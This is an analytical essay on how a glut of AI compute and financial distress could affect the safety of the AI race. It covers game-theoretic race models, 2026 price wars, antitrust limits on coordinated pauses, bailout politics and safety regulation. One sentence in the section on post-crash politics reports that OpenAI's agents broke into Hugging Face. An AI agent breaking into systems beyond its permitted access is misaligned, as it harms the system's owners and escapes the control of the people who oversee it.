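| Cheap compute brings in two rivals | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 72% |
| Cheap compute halves the spread in capability | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Losing becomes costlier | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 75% |
| Mergers leave two labs | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 42% |
| Two labs, losing costlier | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 59% |
| Two evenly matched labs, losing costlier | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 79% |
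| Six evenly matched labs, losing costlier | 6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 91% |
| Two labs, wider spread | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 30% |

A glut could make the race safer mainly by leading labs to merge, but financial distress can cancel most of that benefit. Two desperate, evenly matched labs are more dangerous than the four labs that existed before the glut.

The effect of a merger also depends on which labs merge. Suppose three labs have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, with e at 0.5. If the first buys the second and its capability stays the same, its lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 40%. If the second and third merge instead, and the new lab has a capability of 0.85, the first lab's lead shrinks to 0.05 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

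Cheap compute doesn't always narrow the gaps, since the leader can buy more of it too. The gaps narrow if cheap compute mainly reaches labs that couldn't get enough before, and widen if one rich company takes most of it. The model favours the rich company, because a lab with a long lead can afford to be careful. (It doesn't count the danger of giving one company so much power.)

Financial distress raises e because a lab that would go bankrupt after losing has less to gain from a rival's safe success. At the extreme, its owners would be ruined whether the rival succeeded safely or caused a disaster, so they might treat the two outcomes as equally bad.

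### When cheaper compute buys safety

In the Armstrong model, labs don't pay for anything. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, looked at labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Using X for the compute that a lab puts into each, the equations are

performance = B × X_performance^β

safety = A × X_safety^α ÷ performance^θ.

A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder a model becomes to make safe as it gets more powerful. Safety means the odds that the lab doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one.

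Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical labs, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a lab with a safety value of 4 buys four times as much compute and splits it in the same proportions as before. Its chance of avoiding disaster rises from 80% to 85% if θ is 0.5, but falls to 74% if θ is 1.5. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier AI, so we don't know whether cheap compute would help, even in this simple model.

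A compute discount for one lab can have a different effect from a discount for all labs. A moderate discount may make the race more dangerous by helping the lab compete harder. If the discount is large enough, rivals can hardly compete, and the lab can spend its cheap compute on safety. A glut could give one lab a discount without anyone intending it, since a lab with cash and few commitments would pay the new price while a rival with ten-year contracts paid the old one.

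### Leaders and laggards

A close race can be less dangerous than a lopsided one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models rival countries that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the countries are very hostile and the trailing country is fairly capable, it will risk using the technology early, and the danger falls if it catches up. If they are less hostile, or the trailing country is too weak, it will take that risk only if it catches up.

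The table uses invented numbers to show why. A win is worth 1, a rival's win 0.5, and a disaster 0. Hurrying always brings a 20% chance of disaster.

| Lab's position | Chance of winning if careful | Chance if it hurries | Value of being careful | Value of hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 1% | 5% | 0.505 | 0.425 |
| Close behind | 5% | 30% | 0.525 | 0.550 |
| Level | 50% | 65% | 0.750 | 0.725 |

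A lab prefers to hurry only when it is close behind the leader. A lab far behind would probably lose even if it hurried, and a lab level with the leader already has a good chance of winning without taking the risk. Cheap compute could therefore make a weak lab dangerous by bringing it within reach of the leader, or make a second-placed lab more careful by letting it draw level.

People seem to behave similarly. Players who fell behind in a race game chose the unsafe option more often, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). A company's board has much more to lose than a player in a game, but it may feel the same temptation.

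*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer can backfire, because rivals may respond by using more powerful versions of it. This response could cancel out some of the benefit of the safety research that cheap compute made possible.

### Patience and agreements

Labs that interact repeatedly can reward restraint or punish a rival for breaking an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low, and the leader pauses out of self-interest if it is high enough. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible.

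In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are more likely to pause if they care about profits far in the future. A firm short of money usually cares less about those profits because it may not survive to collect them. Higher interest rates also make future profits worth less today. At a rate of 7%, $100 million in three years is worth $82 million today, compared with $61 million at 18%. CoreWeave faced roughly these two rates in November 2026. Fudenberg and Koh didn't model debt, but their result suggests that financial distress would push labs towards racing.

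They also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information from Armstrong and colleagues. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes an agreement to pause harder to keep. In the Armstrong model, each team makes one choice and there is no agreement to break. The repeated version seems more realistic for labs that release several models a year.

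*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust each other, they all gain a lot from cooperating, they lose little if a rival cheats, they gain little by cheating themselves, and they all lose heavily if everyone cheats. A glut mainly threatens the third condition, that developers lose little if a rival cheats. A lab with a large loan payment due may not survive a few months of lost sales after a rival breaks a promise, though a rich lab can. Mergers would help with trust, since three companies can watch each other more easily than ten.

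Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much a binding agreement could lengthen the "takeoff period", from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when three labs race, but would last 69 months if they shared a common limit on the share of compute they put into research. Gan assumed the 18 months and set the strength of the rivalry to match, so the 69-month estimate is only as reliable as that assumption. A lab that slows down alone delays takeoff much less in the model, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

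Gan's equations can also show how a glut would change the speed of the race if the labs kept putting the same share of compute into research. If spare chips doubled the labs' compute at the start, and it kept growing as before, the takeoff period would shrink from 18 months to about 14. If their compute doubled and then stopped growing, the period would lengthen to about 22 months. A slump in building could therefore slow the labs more than the spare chips sped them up, even if they were just as eager to win.

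### What the models leave out

None of these models includes lenders. A lender can force a lab out of the race by refusing to lend it more, or push the lab to move faster by making its next loan depend on reaching a sales target.

The models also mostly omit the option of leaving the race. Jensen and colleagues note that their model doesn't let labs enter or fully exit, so it can't show a glut bringing in new rivals or driving old ones out. Real labs can stop training frontier models and sell products built on someone else's, or rent out their GPUs as SpaceX did. If leaving pays well, being overtaken isn't a catastrophe for a lab's owners, so they have less reason to gamble. But a glut lowers the value of spare GPUs just when a struggling lab would most want to leave.

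A rival could pay a failing lab to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A company that licenses a failing lab's technology and hires its staff is making a commercial version of this deal, though usually because it wants to develop AI faster.

Another simplification in models of the race is that there is usually one big prize at the end. Real labs earn money along the way, so they compete on price every month, which gives them a separate reason to hurry.

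### Prices and releases in 2026

The table, based on *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), lists the two companies' main launches and price cuts over one summer.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Announces GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | |
| 30 June | | Announces Sonnet 5 |
| 24 July | | Announces Opus 5 |
| 30 July | Cuts Luna's price by 80% | |
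| 10 August | | Makes Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent |
| 21 August | Cuts Sol's price by about 20% for three months | |
| 1 September | | Announces Fable 5.1, with a large discount on text the model has already processed |
| 3 September | Announces GPT-6 Astra | |
| 22 September | Announces GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the previous prices | Announces Opus 5.5, 40% to 60% cheaper to use than Opus 5 |
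| 29 September | Announces GPT-6.1 Sol | |

Woolf calls this a clear tit-for-tat, but doubts that rivalry between the two companies alone explains an 80% cut. Customers can switch models easily, and Chinese open-weight models were much cheaper. In April, DeepSeek had launched a small model that cost 28 cents per million output tokens, against $6 for Luna before its price cut and $1.20 after it. *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reports that by July, Altman was considering cutting the price of OpenAI's flagship software by 75% to counter both Claude and the Chinese models. Both rivals also said they were passing on savings from more efficient models.

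Price wars usually help customers, as Askell and colleagues note, while a race to cut safety can hurt people who never bought the product. But a price war can lead to such a race. Suppose a lab's new model will earn an extra $200 million a month until rivals match it in June. Releasing it in March would earn the lab an extra $600 million, and another month of testing would reduce that to $400 million. The lab will find that month harder to afford if a price war has left it making little money on its older models.

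There is little sign that the price war reduced testing in the one case where something is known about it. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said Opus 5.5 had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing so far and that outside groups had evaluated it too. This is the company's own description, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have tested for longer without a competitor. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after only a week. Woolf considered the first version a dud, which could mean that OpenAI had rushed it.

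Nobody appears to have tested whether tighter money has slowed or hastened releases. The two companies announced eight sets of new models in these 14 weeks, all before the mid-October credit scare. *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic* (Stenlund, 2026) reported in August that investors were already demanding proof that the spending would pay off. *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) adds that, before selling shares, both companies needed to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sustainable.

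Pressure to show a profit could speed up releases, because a new model brings in customers, or slow them down, because training one costs so much. Release dates won't be a fair test of this until 2027, because labs had probably started work on the late-2026 models before credit tightened.

### The labs ask to slow down

The same companies say they want to go more slowly. In July 2026, senior staff at several leading labs signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to "pace the frontier" so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Ten days later, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within hours of each other.

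The labs may be sincere, since in every model above a lab can want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone. Nolan also notes that the September releases were cheaper versions of existing technology, so they didn't advance the frontier much. But a company that expects no agreement loses nothing by calling for one, so the statements are weak evidence of how the labs would respond if offered a binding deal.

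The calls for restraint soon led four paying AI subscribers to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They filed the suit in a federal court in California on 18 September, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that each company may slow down for safety by itself, but object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

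Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them. Felstead (2026) had already warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. The law therefore permits uncoordinated restraint, which is least effective in Gan's model, but may forbid the coordinated restraint that works.

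A glut would make an agreement between labs to slow down more attractive but harder to defend in court. When companies have more capacity than they can sell, an agreement to produce less can raise prices, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Labs that agreed to slow down in a slump might save billions on training and ease the price war. Even if their safety reasons were genuine, a judge would have more reason to suspect a cartel than during a shortage.

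Under the voluntary White House agreement, six companies will hire outside auditors, but Gan points out that the agreement doesn't limit how fast labs can go. Each lab therefore still gains as much as before from going faster.

### If the West goes bust and China doesn't

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a Western bust could help China. American labs would lay off staff, raise prices and turn to military contracts, which would leave much of the world to cheaper Chinese models. Chinese developers have state as well as private funding, so they would be less exposed to a panic on Wall Street. Customers who built Chinese AI into their power grids or phone networks would find it hard to switch back.

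One premise of this argument was that language models were reaching a plateau, but they have improved enormously since. American labs have also responded to competition by cutting prices. Still, the central point about funding is plausible, and Chinese open-weight models have already won customers in the United States and Europe.

Funding that doesn't depend on customers can also pay for data centres that sit idle, as it has in China. Local governments, which backed many of those centres, were already heavily in debt from property and infrastructure. In November 2024 the central government announced a 10 trillion yuan plan (about $1.4 trillion) to help them refinance debts they had kept off their books. Beijing can rescue a favoured AI company more easily than Washington can, but it has many other things to pay for.

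Chips are a tighter limit, because China can't make enough of its own and American rules are meant to keep its companies away from the surplus that a Western bust would create. The most likely benefit to China is therefore that its rivals would slow down. If American labs stopped enlarging their training runs for two years, Chinese developers could catch up without many more chips. But they would also have fewer new American models to learn from, which might hold them back somewhat.

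The gap between the two countries' public models is already only a few months, and narrowing it further could make the race more dangerous. In the Armstrong model, a shorter lead between hostile rivals means less safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the worst case is a capable and hostile country that is close behind, but the danger would fall if China caught up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that governments may avoid safety rules that slow their own developers if they think other countries aren't adopting similar ones.

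The pressure to race also depends on how much each country expects to gain from winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race or accept a moratorium, and argues that self-interest could lead them to the moratorium. Suppose racing carries a 15% chance of disaster, winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0.9. If the other country holds back, even a certain win by racing is worth only 0.85, less than losing safely, so racing makes no sense. If losing safely is worth only 0.5, racing looks attractive. A bust that convinced both governments that AI was a smaller prize would make it easier to agree on a moratorium. A bust that hit only American companies might instead convince China that it could win.

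## What governments do when a building boom fails

Governments can add to an overbuild years before the bust, because lenders who expect a government rescue of failed data centres will finance projects they would otherwise refuse.

### How an expected rescue adds to a boom

Suppose a data centre costs $100 million. Its owners put in $20 million and borrow the rest. It is equally likely to end up worth $150 million or $30 million. The average is $90 million, which is less than the cost, so building it is a mistake.

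Without a rescue, and ignoring interest, lenders need a promise of $130 million to break even, because half the time they would recover only $30 million. The owners would keep $20 million half the time, or $10 million on average, which is less than they put in, so they don't build. If the government guarantees the loan, lenders ask for only $80 million. The owners then keep $70 million half the time, or $35 million on average, so they build. Taxpayers lose $50 million the other half of the time.

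Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. In this example, the owners break even once lenders see a one-in-four chance of a full rescue, even if the government has promised nothing. Because governments are more likely to step in when many companies fail at once, a lender may feel safest making the same bad loan as everyone else.

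### The dispute over a "backstop"

In early November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that a federal "backstop" could attract investment in AI data centres, whose useful life was uncertain. Friar said loan guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing", according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). Friar soon withdrew the suggestion.

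Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). But in an interview released the same day, quoted by Common Dreams, he said AI would matter so much to the economy that the government would end up as "the insurer of last resort". Altman could expect a rescue without asking for one, and lenders who share that expectation will lend more whether or not he asks.

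The White House rejected a federal backstop for AI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, promised "no federal bailout for AI", Tom's Hardware reported, and other officials also ruled one out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). JPMorgan analysts were less sure. In the same month, they worked out who might pay for $5 trillion of AI building over five years and labelled the last $1.4 trillion "Need for Alternative Capital/Government", according to Ramzanali's *After the AI Crash* (2026).

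Governments already help in less visible ways. Ramzanali reports that about 40 US states subsidise data centres. In Missouri, a project that invests $25 million and creates ten jobs can avoid all state and local sales tax. In November 2025 the US Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a Three Mile Island reactor whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. In August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) exempted some data-centre bonds from rules on packaging and selling debt.

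Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call such help a "covert bailout". They take the term from the law professor Cheryl Block, who used it for looser rules or tax relief that prop up an industry without direct payments. Their main example is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which makes it easier to get permits for data centres and power lines. Raskin (2026), in *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA*, makes the same charge. Trump signed the Act on 3 December.

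The label fits the bond exemption better than the permitting law. The exemption helps sellers spread risky debt among more investors, who may later demand a rescue. Faster permits don't repay anyone's loans. In a glut, new data centres would push rents down further and hurt the owners of existing ones.

Electricity customers could pay for a rescue without a vote in Congress. Utilities planned to invest $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School expects that if many data centres closed, some utilities would ask regulators for permission to charge all their customers for the unused equipment. Nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special rates for large users, and some want data centres that close early to pay exit fees.

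Nvidia has offered the kind of guarantee that the White House ruled out. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that the company agreed in August to guarantee $105 billion for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, once the financing, land, power and chips are being arranged. In return, OpenAI will use only Nvidia equipment there. Nvidia's shareholders would bear any loss on the guarantee instead of taxpayers, unless Nvidia itself needed a rescue.

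### Would a refusal last?

An open rescue would face opposition in both parties. Revolving Door Project (2026), in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, urges Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, to rule out public money under any circumstances. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that refusing could win Democrats an enduring majority. On the right, Horowitz (2026) warns in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that Washington is drifting towards another taxpayer rescue.

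Governments can easily refuse a rescue before a crash. On 29 September 2008 the US House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue of the banks. Share prices plunged, and four days later the House passed a revised version.

Whether a government steps in depends largely on who would bear the losses. The US government let WorldCom and Global Crossing go bankrupt. In December 2002 a federal board refused United Airlines a loan guarantee. United went bankrupt within days but kept flying. Ramzanali fears that an AI crash could be more like the 2008 financial crisis, because pension funds, life insurers and retirement accounts have lent to data centres through private credit funds.

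Andrew Odlyzko told the Bulletin that if the AI building boom failed, the Federal Reserve would probably pump cash into the financial system. That could save the lenders while letting AI companies fail. Rescuing lenders would still encourage the next overbuild, because they decide which projects get built.

### Forecasts of the politics after a crash

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a forum post, argues that a crash would be the best chance to restrict AI companies. Their executives would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be angry about the waste. People worried about catastrophe could join the artists, environmentalists and privacy campaigners who already dislike the industry. Together they might win limits on training compute or stricter liability for harm.

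One reader of the post replied that an oversupply would make compute cheap, which would reduce the harm to AI companies. Another expected richer companies to buy the failed ones. In that case, the industry would still have its best-funded lobbyists after its weakest companies were gone.

In Benjamin Todd's gloomier 2024 forecast, people who had warned about powerful AI would look foolish and new laws would stall for years. The forum post contains a partly similar prediction, that the public would "dismiss and ridicule" such warnings. Scherer's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* already presents the bubble and an AI apocalypse as competing dangers.

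In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht explains how this could happen even if AI kept improving quickly. Investors have to bet on particular versions of the future rather than on AI's importance in general, and some of those bets conflict. For example, if a few countries run AI for the whole world, data centres built to give every country its own supply will lose money. As the future becomes clearer, the losing bets collapse. Nervous investors and politicians may take these losses as proof that AI itself was a bubble, and withdraw the political support that other AI investments need.

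Leicht expects the leading developers to survive, because they depend less on any one scenario and have already secured funding for much of their compute. AI policy is in more danger, because most experts on frontier AI earned their reputations by predicting faster progress than others did. A crash would make those experts less credible and discredit both policies that help AI companies, such as easier permits, and safety policies that assume AI will become extremely powerful. Populist attacks on AI would become more attractive.

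Leicht argues that experts who start hedging their forecasts now would only give sceptics something to quote, and that those most closely associated with bold predictions should instead keep quiet for a while after a crash and return when interest revives. Leicht also thinks a crash could help by shifting attention from new products to the risks of powerful models that labs use internally.

Leicht wrote when policymakers were asking whether GPT-5, released in August 2025, had been a flop. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. Evidence like that holds whatever happens to share prices, so ridicule is less likely now than it was then.

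The stock-market crash of November 2026 was a small test of these forecasts, and the results were mixed. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer report that on 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Three weeks later, the White House set the first deadlines for safety checks at AI companies.

### What Congress fixed after WorldCom

A better test is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed during the telecom bust. The energy company Enron had gone bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts, but by the following June the Senate still hadn't voted on a strict accounting bill. On 25 June, WorldCom admitted that it had misreported $3.8 billion of expenses. It had recorded the fees it paid to use other companies' lines as long-term investments. It had leased some of those lines for customers who never came. The Senate passed the bill 97–0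 on 15 July, and President Bush signed the final Act on 30 July, 35 days after WorldCom's admission.

The Act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts. Wilfully certifying false accounts carries up to 20 years in prison. The Act bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and it created a board to inspect the auditors. Independent directors must oversee the audit, and companies must report on their internal controls. Corrections to past accounts became more common at first, as companies checked their books more closely, then less common after 2006.

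None of this stopped companies from building too much, so long as they reported the results honestly. The Act didn't limit bank lending either, and a worse financial crisis followed six years later. In February 2003 the Federal Communications Commission even loosened some telecom rules, voting that the big local phone companies would not have to share most new fibre lines with competitors, partly to encourage investment.

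So the industry quickly lost its influence over fraud law, but not over the rules that affected investment. The same may happen to AI companies. Ramzanali sees no evidence of criminal fraud so far, although some analysts question how slowly companies write down the value of their GPUs. A crash could easily lead to new rules on chip accounting and electricity bills but none on dangerous models. Safety rules would have a better chance of passing if legislators had already drafted them, as Senator Paul Sarbanes had drafted the accounting bill. Leicht's advice to keep quiet looks risky if the chance to pass a law lasts only five weeks.

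### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence looks a lot like the accounting reforms of 2002. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of directors that oversees the other three.

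On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce timetables for technical controls by the end of the year. They promised to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

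The accord lacks the board to inspect auditors and the prison terms for lying executives that made Sarbanes-Oxley strict. Trump called it morally binding. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step, while Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define their own oversight. A lab short of money could hire a cheap auditor, give it a narrow task and still meet the December deadline.

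### Which duties would survive a bust

Companies can drop their promises more easily than they can escape the law. A bankrupt American company that keeps operating must still obey state law, and regulators can keep enforcing safety rules against it, though they may have to wait with other creditors to collect fines.

| Source of the duty | Main requirements | Force | If the company runs short of money |
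|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Safety team, outside auditor, board review | Voluntary | It can narrow or abandon the work |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plan, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Law since January 2026 | The law still applies, but the company can weaken its plan |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Law from January 2027 | The law still applies |
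| European Union's AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the most powerful models | Law, with fines possible since August 2026 | The law applies while the model is on the European market |
| Contracts with customers | Whatever the parties agreed | Binding on the parties | A bankrupt company can often drop them |

The two state laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report accidents, and neither sets a minimum safety budget or testing period. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own safety plan, but it can rewrite the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab could therefore halve its testing without breaking the law.

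California's fines are at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for a lab that expects to earn hundreds of millions from an early release. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $25 billion, the maximum would be $750 million.

State laws may not last either. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. None of the rules in the table protects long-term safety research, and donors may also be less able to fund it after a crash.

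### Buying the surplus

Ramzanali proposes that national laboratories and state computing centres buy failed data centres and turn them into a public cloud for researchers. A California consortium is already planning such a cloud, called CalCompute.

Suppose 20,000 GPUs originally cost $50,000 each, including their share of the building, and an agency buys them for 15% of that price. It pays $150 million, plus about $63 million a year to run them at the earlier illustrative cost of 36 cents an hour each, for a total of about $402 million over four years. If the glut had pushed rents down to 54 cents an hour, renting the same GPUs for four years would cost about $378 million, and the agency could stop at any time. Buying makes more sense if rents are likely to recover, or if the agency mainly wants the site and its power connection.

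Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin, doubts that three-year-old chips sold at very low prices would help newcomers challenge the technology giants. But old chips are still good enough for much safety testing, at least on open-weight models.

Public purchases can also create moral hazard, because builders who expect the government to buy their surplus will build more of it. Ramzanali warns public bidders not to push up the price. If governments bid only in bankruptcy auctions and capped their bids well below construction cost, the owners and lenders would bear most of the loss.

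### Keeping track of chips and customers

A wave of bankruptcies would scatter GPUs among many new owners. A government could require bulk sellers to report each GPU's serial number and the buyer's name. If each report cost $10, this would add just over 0.1% to the price of a $7,500 GPU.

Inspectors wouldn't have to visit every chip. If 1% of the chips on a buyer's list had gone missing, a random check of 300 would find at least one missing with a probability of

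1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The register would show where the chips were, but not what anyone was doing with them. A smuggler also wouldn't report the next sale, so the register would work only if inspectors could punish the last known owner.

Identity checks by cloud companies cover customers who rent computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those training large models. The November 2026 export rule already requires similar checks at some overseas data centres.

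Suppose a thorough check on a customer costs $2,000. Renting 1,000 GPUs for a month at $2 an hour each costs $1.46 million, so the check would add only 0.14%. But renting eight GPUs for a day costs $384, so the check would cost more than five times as much as the computing. A government would probably exempt small customers. It could then catch companies training large models in secret, but it would miss most criminals, because eight GPUs are enough for them.

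### Conditions on a rescue or a sale

If the government rescues AI companies, Ramzanali wants the public to get something in return, such as shares. The government set a precedent in August 2025, when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, reports that Trump was considering stakes in AI companies too.

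The government could also demand a minimum safety budget, access for outside testers and a veto over any sale of the model's weights. These conditions would cost taxpayers little beyond the rescue itself. However, a government that fears a financial panic within days has little bargaining power. Publishing the terms in advance would help, and owners who knew they would lose most of their shares would have less reason to count on a rescue. But owning part of a lab would give the government a financial reason to favor quick product releases.

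A lab's buyer is harder to regulate, because California's SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models and may not cover a buyer that only runs a model it bought. New York's legislature addressed this problem in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which transferred the developer's duties to anyone who bought all the rights to a model. The governor signed the Act that December on condition that legislators amend it to be closer to California's law.

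The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that a bankruptcy trustee couldn't abandon sites full of leaking toxic oil in violation of state safety laws. A court might similarly refuse to let a bankrupt lab sell a dangerous model without safeguards, but the court would probably need a clear law to rely on.

If safety duties cost the buyer of a failed lab $10 million a year for three years, bidders would offer about $30 million less, and the lab's creditors would bear much of that cost. Legislators would do better to impose the duties before a lab borrows heavily, so that lenders can allow for the lower sale price.
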